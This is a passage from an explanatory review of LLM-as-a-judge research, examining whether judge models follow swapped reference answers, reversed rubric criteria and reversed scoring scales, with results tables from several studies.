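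Self-consistency made little difference. A majority vote can remove random errors, but if a judge tends to give an answer the wrong grade, most of its five votes will probably be wrong too. Repeating a verdict is therefore useful for measuring how stable it is, but much less useful for correcting a judge that doesn't follow the edited reference answer.

Chain of thought usually made the problem worse. With type-changing swaps, it widened the gap on all four datasets, and adding self-consistency brought the gap on NQ-Open to 83.8 points. With a gap that large, GPT-4o could have been right at most 16.2% of the time with the swapped references, even if it had been perfect with the original ones. Asking a model to reason may lead it to recall the facts that the task requires it to ignore.

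PopQA was the exception. With type-preserving swaps, chain of thought lowered the gap there from 27.1 to 15.7, which was better than the direct prompt did. A possible reason is that GPT-4o has little information about many of the obscure people in PopQA, so its reasoning only compared names. With type-changing swaps, the gap on PopQA rose from 42.1 to 63.3. This fits the explanation, because a judge needs no information about a person to tell that "to preserve slavery" isn't their father.

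Another prompt taught the task through worked examples. It asked who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 World Cup and gave three different gold targets: Gianluigi Buffon, Jens Lehmann and an invented winner, Joyce John II. The answer "Buffon" was correct under the first target and incorrect under the other two. Only a rule that follows the reference can explain these grades, which was not true of the examples about Obama's daughters. The researchers conclude that the failure persists under common prompt-based remedies, but the examples' design is worth copying. For an edited rubric, the equivalent would show the 300-word answer with its new grade and a reason that mentions the new definition.

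### Whether stronger judges do better

The researchers conclude that the failure persists across model sizes, and size does make little difference for most of their judges. On SciQ with type-preserving swaps, the gap was 48.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 41.1 for both the 70B version and GPT-4.1.

But the gap for GPT-5 was only 2.3 points, and the thinking version of Qwen-3-30B had a gap of 13.8. The Qwen-3 results are more informative because the researchers tested two sizes with and without thinking.

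| RPAG on SciQ | 4 billion parameters | 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 44.3 | 49.3 |
| Qwen-3, thinking version | 39.1 | 13.8 |

The larger model did slightly worse than the smaller one without thinking, but far better with it. Size seems to help when a model has also learned to reason at length, although four results on one dataset are not firm evidence of this. The small thinking model had not mastered the task. It accepted 92.7% of the answers that matched the false reference, but marked only 24.0% of the original answers incorrect.

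These results seem at odds with the failure of chain of thought with GPT-4o. Training may explain the difference. Developers train thinking models to reason through a problem before they answer, whereas the chain-of-thought prompt only had an ordinary model give a few points. A model trained to reason might recheck the instructions and infer that its own knowledge is irrelevant. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many other ways.

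Type-changing swaps on NQ-Open also lowered GPT-5's accuracy by about 12 points, to about 77%. It still accepted 95.8% of the answers that matched the false reference, but it marked only 58.5% of the original answers incorrect.

So the claim that capacity doesn't help is too broad. It is fairly accurate for larger models without thinking, but the best judge in the experiment nearly closed the gap on the dataset where most others did worst. None of the thirteen judges is newer than GPT-5, released in August 2025, so the average result probably overstates the problem for the strongest judges in use a year later.

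### Why absurd swaps may exaggerate the problem

A person who saw "Bing Russell" recorded as Mowgli's main enemy would probably suspect a clerical error and might ask the test's owners about it before grading. The judge could not ask, and it had no grade for a reference that looks wrong among its three options, so marking the answer incorrect may have been its only way to flag the error.

Random references also differ from most errors in real answer keys, which are more likely to be a wrong year or the name of someone who has since left office. Such an error may contradict what the judge learned in training, but it is weaker evidence that the whole entry is corrupt.

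GPT-4o's results suggest that absurdity does matter. Changing the type of the answer raised its gap from 37.3 to 49.0 points on NQ-Open and from 27.1 to 42.1 on PopQA. On SciQ the increase was much smaller, from 48.7 to 52.2. This may be because many SciQ answers are ordinary nouns, such as "volcanoes", while the researchers sorted answers by categories meant for names, dates and quantities. A swap meant to preserve the answer's type could then replace one noun with an unrelated one. If so, the SciQ results are among the least realistic in the experiment, though they include some of its most striking numbers.

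Type-changing swaps may also cause grading errors that have nothing to do with the judge relying on its own knowledge. With the original reference in the prompt, GPT-5 correctly graded only 78.9% of the type-changed answers on NQ-Open. It probably didn't grade the rest as matching the reference. It may have graded them as not attempting the question because they were the wrong kind of answer, which would be an error under the researchers' labels.

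The researchers defend artificial swaps as a way to create a clear conflict, and argue that a judge should follow the reference regardless of what it believes. They also conclude that the failure persists across types of swap, so absurdity probably doesn't explain all of it. GPT-5 was asked to write plausible mistakes, such as a nearby number or another person from the same show. These are a better guide to how a judge will handle a corrected answer key than swaps like Bing Russell.

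### A reference states a fact, a criterion sets a convention

Following a reference too closely can also lead a judge to give correct answers low scores. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 26 answers that a dataset's reference-based labels marked incorrect but human annotators judged factually correct. Judges given only the references gave these answers mean scores between 0.291 and 0.339, while judges given retrieved facts instead gave them 0.645 to 0.780. In a larger set of 624 answers, grading against the references was too strict 66 times and too lenient five times, mostly because the references were incomplete.

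A judge that overrules a reference can therefore be useful, because a reference is usually meant to identify true answers. Training a judge never to overrule one would make it fail more correct answers whenever the answer key has a gap. The owners of the Mowgli question would presumably want to know that their key was wrong.

Unlike a reference answer, a definition of "concise" is a convention and cannot be false. If judges resist references mainly because they believe them false, they should resist new definitions less. If they resist anything that departs from what was usual in their training, they could resist a new definition of "concise" in a similar way. The swapped-reference experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because every false reference in it was also unusual.

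Some rubric criteria contain facts as well as conventions. An example in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* requires a reply about high blood pressure to name a standard second-line drug class and a correct starting dose that agrees with guidelines. The rubric's owners choose whether to require a dose, but which dose is correct depends on medical knowledge. If the guidelines change and the owners write a new dose into the rubric, a judge that learned the old dose in training may consider the new one a mistake, as GPT-4o did with Bing Russell. The swapped-reference results apply most directly to edits like this one. The owners could reduce the conflict by stating in the rubric that the guideline has changed and when.

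## Criteria reversed while the answers stay the same

Two experiments reversed the criterion and left the answers unchanged. Researchers call a criterion altered like this a counterfactual criterion. This test is closer to a typical rubric edit than one that uses a false reference answer. Most rubric edits change a convention, while a false reference answer tests how a judge handles facts.

In both experiments, judges often failed to change their verdicts when the criterion was reversed. The detailed results suggest this was mostly because one judge could barely assess the answers and the others tended to choose whichever answer came first, rather than because they were still applying the original criterion.

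### Reversed criteria for health advice

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* used HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of health conversations in which clinicians wrote criteria for each conversation. The researchers sampled 1,000 conversations with answers from two small open models, Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. A third small model, Mistral-7B, rewrote the criteria to reverse their meaning, and the researchers inspected the reversed criteria by hand. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then decided whether each answer met the original criterion and whether it met the reversed one.

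If a reversal is exact, every answer satisfies one version of the criterion and violates the other, so the verdict should always change. The flip rate is the share of cases in which it does.

| Verdicts on the original and reversed criterion | Gemma's answers | Llama's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | 168 (16.8%) | 322 (32.2%) |
| "Satisfied" both times | 8 (0.8%) | 31 (3.1%) |
| "Violated" both times | 824 (82.4%) | 646 (64.7%) |

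Nearly all the unchanged verdicts were "violated". A judge that was still applying the original criterion would have kept its "satisfied" verdicts too, but this one changed most of them. The paper reports that 125 verdicts on Gemma's answers changed in one direction and 43 in the other, but it doesn't specify the directions. If 43 verdicts changed from "satisfied" to "violated", the judge reversed 84% of its 51 original "satisfied" verdicts. The same calculation for Llama's answers gives 70 out of 101, or 69%. If the larger numbers are the changes from "satisfied" to "violated", both percentages are higher.

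An answer can violate both versions of a criterion, which may be one reason for so many double failures. Suppose the original requires the correct starting dose of a drug and the reversed version requires an incorrect one. An answer that never mentions a dose fails both, and the judge is right to mark it that way. The researchers checked that the meaning was reversed, but a pair of criteria can pass that check even when an answer can fail both.

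The judge may also have confused satisfying a criterion with being a good answer. Some HealthBench criteria describe faults, and the grading prompt reproduced in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) has the judge decide whether the criterion is met, "not whether the response is good or not". A reversed criterion can also describe a fault, such as "does not advise the patient to see a doctor". An answer without that advice satisfies the reversed criterion, but a judge that treats "satisfied" as praise would still mark it "violated", as under the original criterion.

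That would be a real case of a judge relying on its own standards instead of the rubric's. The paper does not reproduce Qwen's prompt, so readers can't tell whether it contained a similar warning. But the explanation does not easily account for the "satisfied" verdicts, since a judge grading overall quality should have kept those as well.

The flip rate also depended on which model wrote the answers. With the same judge and method, it was almost twice as high for Llama's answers as for Gemma's. A team therefore cannot assume that a flip rate measured on one set of answers will hold for another.

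### Reversed answers under an unchanged criterion

The researchers also ran the opposite test, in which the criterion stayed the same and the answer changed. They sampled 500 conversations and chose one criterion for each. Mistral-7B wrote one answer meant to satisfy the criterion and another meant to violate it, and Qwen judged the two separately. After the checks, 493 pairs remained.

| Qwen's verdicts on the pair | Pairs | Share |
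|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 186 | 37.7% |
| Both wrong | 88 | 17.8% |
| "Satisfied" for both answers | 107 | 21.7% |
| "Violated" for both answers | 112 | 22.7% |

About 60% of Qwen's individual verdicts were right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If its two verdicts on each pair were independent and each had a 60% chance of being right, Qwen would get both right in 36% of pairs and both wrong in 16%. The actual figures are very close to these, so low accuracy is enough to explain the result.

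No criterion changed in this test, so the failures cannot have come from continuing to apply an old one. The judge's decisions barely depended on what the answers contained. Because a judge has to process an answer's content before it can apply any criterion, this result makes the judge's failure to react to reversed criteria much weaker evidence that it was still applying the original ones.

Low accuracy doesn't fully explain the results for the reversed criteria, though. A judge whose verdicts were independent and right 60% of the time would have changed its verdict in about 52% of cases, far more than the 16.8% for Gemma's answers. Something kept the verdicts at "violated", and it probably wasn't a fixed habit, because Qwen gave "satisfied" in about half of its verdicts on Mistral's answers, but only 9% on Gemma's and 19% on Llama's. Mistral could see the criterion when it wrote its answers,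 so they probably addressed its subject. Gemma and Llama were only replying to the patient and could easily have left the subject out, which fits the example of the missing dose.

Some of Qwen's apparent errors may come from Mistral's mistakes. With only 7 billion parameters, Mistral may not know enough medicine to write an answer that satisfies a clinician's criterion, and the researchers acknowledge that faulty answers or ambiguous criteria may have contributed. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) used a more careful method on HealthBench in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*. They had GPT-5.6-Terra, a much stronger model, make minimal edits to existing answers so that they would pass or fail every criterion in a rubric. They then scored the edited answers on a different rubric for the same conversation. Edits meant to fail one rubric tended to lower the score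 on the other, but edits meant to pass one did not reliably raise it.

This may be because removing content makes an answer fail many criteria at once, while adding content helps only with the criteria it addresses. If so, answers from weak models should fail both the original and reversed forms of many criteria.

The experiment also has no baseline for random variation. The paper lists a temperature of 1.0 for all its model queries, which makes output vary between runs, and reports no repeat runs. Some of the 168 changed verdicts on Gemma's answers might have changed under the original criterion too, so even a flip rate of 16.8% could overstate how much the judge responded to the new one. *JudgeSense* (2026), a test of 25 judges on 880 items, compares the effect of rewording a request with each judge's agreement with itself, and recommends that others report this baseline.

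The paper's counterfactual tests used only one judge, a small one, so they can't support its claim that the findings do not reflect a limit of model capacity. A tendency to answer "violated" is also not universal. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared three language-model judges on two sets of yes-or-no criteria and found no shared tendency towards either verdict.

### Four versions of each criterion

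*When Accuracy Hides Path Dependence*, a manuscript by the independent researcher Uyar, uses a stricter design. Uyar groups test prompts into "criterion families". Each family keeps the same task and two candidate answers but has four versions of the criterion: a base version, two paraphrases of it, and a counterfactual version that should make the other answer win. Each version appears in two prompts, one for each order of the answers, so a family has eight prompts.

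The judge does not write its verdict. Uyar records the probability that the model assigns to "A" and "B" as its next word and gives each answer c a score:

S(c) = ½[ln p(label of c in the first order) + ln p(label of c in the second order)]

The answer with the higher score wins. Suppose the judge gives answer 1 a probability of 0.9 when it comes first, which leaves 0.1 for answer 2. With the order reversed, the judge gives answer 2 a probability of 0.8 and answer 1 a probability of 0.2. It has picked the first answer both times, but answer 1 wins with a score of −0.86 against −1.26 because the judge favoured the first position slightly more when answer 1 was in it. If the judge had given 0.9 to whichever answer came first, the scores would be equal, which Uyar records as a tie and counts as an error.

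This method removes the randomness of sampled text and reveals when a verdict depends on the order. The manuscript then uses four main measures.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Base accuracy | Share of families in which the judge picks the right winner under the base criterion |
| Group criterion fidelity | Share of families in which it picks the right winner under all four versions |
| Sensitivity | Of the families it gets right under the base criterion, the share it also gets right under the counterfactual one |
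| Invariance | Of the families it gets right under the base criterion, the share it also gets right under both paraphrases |

For example, if a judge gets 80 of 100 families right under the base criterion, its base accuracy is 0.80. If it gets 60 of those 80 right under the counterfactual criterion, its sensitivity is 0.75, and if it gets 72 of them right under both paraphrases, its invariance is 0.90. If it gets 55 of the 100 families right under every version, its group criterion fidelity is 0.55.

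A judge that changed its verdict after every edit would look perfectly sensitive, so invariance must be measured along with sensitivity. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), which applies the same idea to edited answers, proves that sensitivity cannot be interpreted without a measure of invariance. The HealthBench experiment included no paraphrases, so it measured sensitivity but not invariance.

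Group criterion fidelity requires a judge to get all four versions in a family right, so it can never exceed base accuracy. A judge that was right 78.3% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four right in only 37.6% of families. A gap between group criterion fidelity and base accuracy therefore does not prove that a judge ignores changes to the criterion. Sensitivity is more direct evidence of that.

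### Answer keys and true biographies

Uyar tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 600 families from each of two tasks. In QA-Key, the criterion is an official answer key for a question about a birthplace, a date, a capital or a currency. The counterfactual key contains a wrong answer of the same type.

BioRubric removes the conflict with known facts. Its candidates are two short biographies of the same person, both accurate according to Wikidata, a public database. Both state the person's occupation, but they differ in one other fact, such as an award or a field of work. The original rubric gives more weight to one of the differing facts, and the counterfactual rubric gives more weight to the other.

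In the family about Loretta Graziano Breuning, one biography says she worked in happiness and the other says management. The base rubric favours happiness and the counterfactual rubric favours management. Under all four versions of the rubric, Llama chose a different biography when the order of the two was changed. When its results were averaged over both orders, Llama preferred management under the base rubric and happiness under the counterfactual one.

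Llama's overall verdict changed when the rubric changed, but it was wrong both times. The HealthBench flip rate would have counted this as a success, because it records any change of verdict after a reversal and has no independent label for the correct verdict. Uyar's measures count the case as a failure on base accuracy and group criterion fidelity. Sensitivity and invariance exclude it because they cover only families that the judge gets right under the base rubric.

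| Task and judge | Base accuracy | Group criterion fidelity | Sensitivity | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-Key, Qwen2.5-14B | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| QA-Key, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| BioRubric, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.783 | 0.498 | 0.740 | 0.896 |
| BioRubric, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.727 | 0.217 | 0.429 | 0.775 |

Both judges were almost perfect on QA-Key, even when the key was false. This is surprising because in the swapped-reference experiment, Llama-3.1-8B was 48 points less accurate with false references than with true ones. The format probably explains much of the difference. In QA-Key, the judge has to choose between two answers, one of which matches the key. It cannot reject both, as GPT-4o often did when a reference was false.

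One of the few failures on QA-Key clearly shows a judge relying on prior knowledge instead of the key. On a question about the currency of São Tomé and Príncipe, Qwen chose the dobra under all four keys, including the one that named the Eastern Caribbean dollar. The order of the answers made no difference.

On BioRubric, where neither answer was false, the judges did much worse. Llama picked the new winner in only 42.9% of the families it had got right under the base rubric, which is below chance. Both judges did better with paraphrases than with the counterfactual rubric. These figures are averages over two orders. They suggest that the judges chose a biography and kept it when the rubric changed, but the separate results for each order show a different pattern.

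### Order effects in the failed families

Uyar examined 50 BioRubric failures by each judge and labelled the cause.

| Cause | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict depended on the order of the answers | 34 | 36 |
| The judge directly failed to follow the criterion | 15 | 3 |
| The scores were tied | 1 | 11 |

Llama picked the biography listed first in 92.2% of prompts. In 599 of the 600 families, its choice depended on the order under at least one version of the rubric. Its averaged verdicts therefore depend mostly on how strongly it favoured the first position in each order. If the difference between orders barely changes when the rubric does, the same biography wins again, and Llama appears to be still applying the old rubric.

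An evaluation that shows each pair of answers in only one order would hide the cause. The rubric's owners could find it by swapping the two answers.

However, the audit may understate how often judges directly fail to follow the criterion, because Uyar labelled failures that showed both problems as order effects. In the 184 families where the order never changed Qwen's choice, its group criterion fidelity was still 21.7 points below its base accuracy, compared with 31.5 points in the other 416. This implies that about 40 of the 171 families that Qwen got right under the base rubric but failed elsewhere, nearly a quarter, had no order effect. Direct failure was therefore the less common problem for Qwen, but still a substantial one. Llama can't be checked in the same way because it had only one family where the order never changed its choice.

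Order effects and a judge's own preferences could also interact. Qwen's choice depended on the order in 38.8% of the counterfactual cases and 29.3% of the base cases. Each prompt contained only one rubric, so the judge could not tell which rubric was the base, and something in the items must have made the counterfactual versions harder. Qwen may have mildly preferred whichever fact the base rubric rewarded. A rubric that rewarded the other fact would then leave the two biographies nearly even, and the order could decide between them. The manuscript does not test this.

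On QA-Key, most of Qwen's failures were direct (7 of 10), while most of Llama's were order effects (13 of 17). Known facts therefore seem able to override a criterion in some cases, but there was little opportunity for this on BioRubric.

None of this explains the HealthBench results, because that judge saw one answer at a time.

### Stricter instructions to follow the criterion

Uyar tried to fix this by telling both judges more firmly to follow the criterion exactly. On QA-Key, this closed Qwen's small gap between base accuracy and fidelity and almost closed Llama's. The results on BioRubric were mixed.

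| BioRubric | Standard prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, base accuracy | 0.783 | 0.863 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, group criterion fidelity | 0.498 | 0.670 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, choices that depended on the order | 29.2% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base accuracy | 0.727 | 0.577 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, group criterion fidelity | 0.217 | 0.132 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choices that depended on the order | 94.4% | 99.8% |

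Qwen improved on every measure but still failed at least one version in a third of the families. Its sensitivity rose from 0.740 to about 0.85, so it responded better to changes in the rubric.

Llama got worse with the strict prompt, picking the first biography 99.4% of the time, and its ties more than doubled. In the family about the film director Claude Sautet, whose two biographies named different films, its choice depended on the order of the biographies under every version of the rubric, and the base version ended in a tie. The longer instruction seems to have made the model attend even less to the biographies, though the manuscript does not test why.

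The gap between Llama's base accuracy and its fidelity narrowed from 51.0 to 44.5 points, but only because base accuracy fell further than fidelity did. The smaller gap could be mistaken for an improvement, so the individual scores matter more than the difference between them.

In the swapped-reference experiment, a warning to grade only by the reference helped GPT-4o on every dataset but didn't close the gap. Qwen's improvement fits that pattern. A stricter instruction is therefore worth trying after a rubric is changed, but Llama's results are a good reason to test it first on the judge being used, with the answers in both orders.

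### Evidence from newer judges

All three judges are small open models that predate the strongest judges of 2026. The tasks were also artificial, since real rubrics seldom ask whether a biography mentions happiness or management, although their owners do sometimes change the weights of criteria, as in BioRubric. The experiments never revised a rubric that a judge was already using, and no prompt contained an earlier version of the criterion, so a judge that kept its verdict could not have been copying the old wording.

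Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment with a frontier judge from 2026. Some studies have tested stronger models using related designs, and those models did better but were still far from perfect.

In *Multi-Crit*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) collected human preferences on pairs of answers to questions about images. Different criteria often favoured different answers, for instance when one answer was more thorough and the other more concise. The judge saw one criterion at a time. For each pair of criteria that favoured different answers, the researchers checked whether the judge got both verdicts right. Random guessing would do so 25% of the time. GPT-5 got both right in 38.5% of cases on open-ended questions and 56.6% on reasoning problems. OpenAI's o4-mini had the best score on the reasoning problems, 65.8%.

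Ordinary mistakes explain most of these failures. GPT-5 was right about single criteria 68.5% of the time on open-ended questions, so two independent verdicts would both be right about 47% of the time. It fell 8 or 9 points short of that, and only this shortfall suggests that it favoured the same answer regardless of the criterion. On the reasoning problems the shortfall was about 3 points, and o4-mini had none. Xiong and colleagues also made the test harder by removing pairs on which three strong judges agreed. The criteria concerned different qualities of an answer, whereas an edited rubric gives two versions of the same criterion.

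Training can help a model follow a changed criterion. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao et al., 2024) introduces a dataset in which the better of two answers depends on the criterion. For an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one criterion is the use of nutritional facts and history, and the other is coverage of the effect on the food industry. Existing models did better when shown the criterion but sometimes failed to take it fully into account. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on such reversals, and it outperformed GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B on their tests, so small size alone does not prevent a model from following a criterion.

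Order effects are likely to be weaker in newer judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that position bias is smaller in stronger judges but still present, so a team that uses a frontier model to compare answers can expect some verdicts to depend on the order of the answers.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) contains the test on 2026 judges that is closest to a real rubric edit. The judges read records of an AI agent's actions, along with a safety policy, and labelled the behaviour safe or unsafe. The researchers kept the records fixed and replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks. For example, "must not" became "should avoid", and "any violation" became "clear and significant violations".

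The researchers also measured how often verdicts change when a policy's meaning stays the same. The repeat floor is the share of verdicts that change when they rerun an identical prompt. The paraphrase floor is the share that change when they reword a policy without altering its meaning. Three annotators confirmed that each rewording preserved the meaning. The table shows how far rewording raised the rate above the repeat floor.

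| Judge | Changed from strict to lenient policy | Repeat floor | Extra changes from rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 5.0% | 3.5 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 6.8% | 1.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 6.3% | −0.8 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 1.1% | 7.6 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 0.7% | 3.6 points |

All but one of the 516 verdict changes from the strict to the lenient policy went from unsafe to safe, as they should, so these judges were clearly responding to the policy. The figures don't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that judges respond to real changes and to mere rewording "with comparable strength". Rewording had its largest effect on Gemini 3 Flash, where restructuring the policy's sentences changed 10.4% of verdicts beyond the repeat floor, while the lenient policy changed 35.0%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest judge in the test,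 rewording had no measurable effect beyond random variation, while the lenient policy changed 59% of verdicts.

A relaxed threshold is easier to follow than a reversal, because the policy still describes the same dangers and "unsafe" keeps its usual meaning. It is also closer to the changes rubric owners make, such as raising the limit for a "concise" answer from 100 words to 200. But unchanged verdicts are harder to interpret, because a verdict of "unsafe" both times may be correct. An agent that commits a serious violation is unsafe under both policies, just as a 300-word answer fails under both word limits. Someone would have to establish which verdicts should have changed before concluding from Claude Haiku's 32% and DeepSeek's 70.5% that Haiku followed the new policy less faithfully.

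## Scoring scales with the numbers reversed

When a judge fails to follow a reversed criterion, it may be applying the old one or it may be unable to assess the answers. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reduced this ambiguity by reversing only the numbers on the scale and not the criteria, so that "5 = excellent" became "1 = excellent". The judge looks for the same qualities in the same answer and only has to report its verdict with a different number.

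*Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023) had already tried this outside grading, and found that ChatGPT's ratings of its own personality were very different when the meaning of the scale was reversed. Kim and colleagues tried the reversal on judges, including several models from 2026.

### One answer on two scales

Suppose a judge considers a summary good, one level below excellent. On the normal five-point scale, that is a 4. On the reversed scale, where 1 is excellent and 5 is very poor, it is a 2. To compare the two scores, the researchers convert the reversed one back:

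converted score = (lowest score + highest score) − reversed score

A judge that gives a summary 4 out of 5 on the usual scale should give it 2 when the scale is reversed so that 1 is best. Subtracting the reversed score from 6 converts it back to the usual scale, so the 2 becomes a 4 and the verdicts agree. A judge that kept using the usual scale would output 4 again, which would convert to 2, as if the judge now considered the summary poor.

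On a five-point scale, a reversed score of 3 converts to 3, so answers scored 3 can't show whether a judge ignored the reversal. If a judge always ignored it, its converted scores would match its original scores only on those answers. On a ten-point scale, where the conversion is 11 minus the score, they would never match.

None of the judges came close to this. Even GPT-4o-mini, one of the weaker ones, gave matching scores to half the answers on a ten-point scale. So the judges followed the new numbering much of the time. The experiment measures how often the new numbering changed their verdicts.

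### Agreement compared with a repeat run

Each judge scored every answer twice with the normal rubric and once with the reversed one. Flip agreement is the share of answers for which the first normal score equals the converted score. Floor agreement is the share for which the two normal scores are equal. The researchers subtract one from the other:

deficit = floor agreement − flip agreement

The second normal run measures random variation, which remains even at a temperature of 0. Results from two judges on SummEval, a benchmark of news summaries, show how much this matters.

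| Judge | Floor agreement | Flip agreement | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.977 | 0.808 | 0.169 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.862 | 0.819 | 0.042 |

Gemma and GPT-5.4 do about equally well on flip agreement, but reversing the scale affects Gemma's scores much more. Out of 100 scores, Gemma changed about 2 when the researchers repeated the normal prompt and 19 when they reversed the scale. GPT-5.4 changed about 14 and 18 in the same two tests, so reversal added little to its usual variation. Gemma ranks second of the seven judges on flip agreement and sixth on the deficit.

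A judge with a small deficit can still be unreliable. GPT-5.4 gave about one summary in seven a different score on a simple repeat, so anyone choosing between these judges would also need to see the floor agreement.

The deficit also treats every change of score alike, whether the judge moves from 5 to 4 or from 5 to 1. This is a serious limitation, because a judge that keeps the usual convention on a five-point scale turns a 5 into a 1 and a 4 into a 2, so any change is two or four points. The paper doesn't report how large the changes were. If most were one point, the judges were probably using the scale slightly differently rather than mistaking its direction.

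### Results for seven judges

The researchers used five benchmarks. SummEval supplied 1,600 summaries, and BiGGen-Bench supplied 2,780 answers, each with a rubric written for its task. MT-Bench consists of conversations, which the judges scored from 1 to 10. JudgeBench has pairs of answers in which exactly one is correct, and RewardBench has pairs that differ in helpfulness or safety. The judges scored the answers in each pair separately. The table shows the deficits.

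| Judge | SummEval | BiGGen-Bench | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.169 | 0.123 | 0.333 | 0.140 | 0.222 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.077 | 0.044 | 0.124 | 0.022 | 0.082 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.049 | 0.064 | 0.150 | 0.011 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.027 | 0.053 | 0.120 | 0.043 | 0.044 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.249 | 0.242 | 0.272 | 0.161 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.042 | 0.008 | 0.067 | 0.017 | 0.117 |
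| GPT-5.4 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.155 | 0.000 | 0.017 |

Of the 35 deficits, 34 are positive and one is zero. Thirty exceed 0.02, the researchers' threshold for a violation, and 25 of those have 95% confidence intervals entirely above zero. Random variation alone would have produced some negative values, so the effect of reversal is real. Its size varies widely. The deficits on MT-Bench aren't comparable with the others because exact agreement is harder on a longer scale.

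Neither larger nor newer models were reliably better. Qwen3.5-122B had a larger deficit than Qwen3.5-27B on four of the five benchmarks, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because Qwen3.5-122B uses only about 10 billion of its parameters for each token. GPT-5-mini did better than the older GPT-4o-mini on every benchmark except RewardBench, but Gemma-4-31B, which is also recent, had some of the largest deficits.

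The figures for the three proprietary judges are less certain. The researchers ran the open models on the full benchmarks, but they seem to have tested the proprietary judges on samples of about 120 BiGGen-Bench answers, since those judges' agreement rates are all multiples of 1/120. If so, GPT-5-mini's deficit of 0.008 would come from a single answer.

### List order, format and favourite numbers

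A positive deficit shows that the reversal affects a judge's scoring, but a habit of treating higher numbers as better is only one possible cause. Another is the order of the levels. If a rubric lists its levels from 1 to 5, reversing their meanings puts the best description first instead of last. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) rotated the levels through every position and found that some judges favoured particular positions. On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from a judge with no such preference.

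That may help explain the large deficits of its successor, Gemma-4-31B. But the two judges that appear in both experiments don't fit the pattern well. Xu and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B tended to favour the last option and gpt-oss-120B had little or no preference, yet their deficits on BiGGen-Bench were similar, at 0.053 and 0.044.

Judges may also react to any unfamiliar layout. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Li, Dou and colleagues listed the levels from 5 down to 1 but kept each number's usual meaning. This changed 20% to 24% of GPT-4o's scores and up to 46% of those from Qwen3-8B, a small model. Some of these changes are random, because Li and colleagues did not subtract the share of scores that change when the same prompt is run again. Still, the rates are as high as the 19% of scores that Gemma-4-31B changed on SummEval after a full reversal. Kim and colleagues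 have no measure of how many scores change when the prompt is only reworded, so they can't separate the effect of direction from that of an altered prompt.

A third possibility is that a judge tends to produce certain numbers whatever the scale. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, 2026) asked five small open models for random numbers to measure which ones they produced most often. Correcting the models' scores for these tendencies usually brought the scores closer to human ratings on three of four tasks. On a reversed scale, a judge that tends to produce 4 can appear to be following the usual convention that higher is better, but only when it scores good answers.

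| Output on the reversed scale | Good answer | Poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 4 |
| From a judge that keeps the usual convention | 4 | 2 |
| From a judge that always gives 4 | 4 | 4 |

The results for poor answers would distinguish the two, but Kim and colleagues report only overall agreement.

The prompts could also cause errors. In the normal SummEval prompt, the researchers tell the judge to give 5, the "top score", only when flaws are hard to find, and 4 or below for even a minor flaw. The BiGGen-Bench prompt includes a model answer labelled "Score 5". All these lines have to change when the scale is reversed. The researchers say the prompts are otherwise identical but print only the normal versions, so readers can't check whether every line was changed. If one had stayed the same, the judge would have received contradictory instructions.

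*Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) gives more direct evidence that the usual meaning of a number can override its definition. Five recent models rated political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 scales. Some toxicity scales ran from a negative number to a positive one, with 0 defined as the middle. The models still appeared to read 0 as "not toxic", and they placed many more texts in the high-toxicity category than they did on scales without negative numbers.

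Changing one feature of a scale, such as its range or its use of negative numbers, moved roughly 20% of texts from one of three categories to another. Jo and colleagues expected that if vague criteria were the cause, a detailed rubric would reduce these shifts, but it changed the rate by less than one percentage point. This suggests that the difficulty is in converting a judgment into a number. Their figures, like those of Li and colleagues, include random variation between runs.

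### Which criteria were most affected

SummEval and BiGGen-Bench grade separate qualities, so Kim and colleagues could compare the deficits by criterion. On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their largest deficit on coherence or relevance and their smallest on consistency, which measures whether the source article supports the summary. The seventh, GPT-5.4, had its largest deficit, 0.087, on consistency.

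On BiGGen-Bench, theory of mind (reasoning about what other people think) was among the three most affected abilities for six judges. Grounding (keeping to the information provided) was the least affected, with an average deficit of 0.040.

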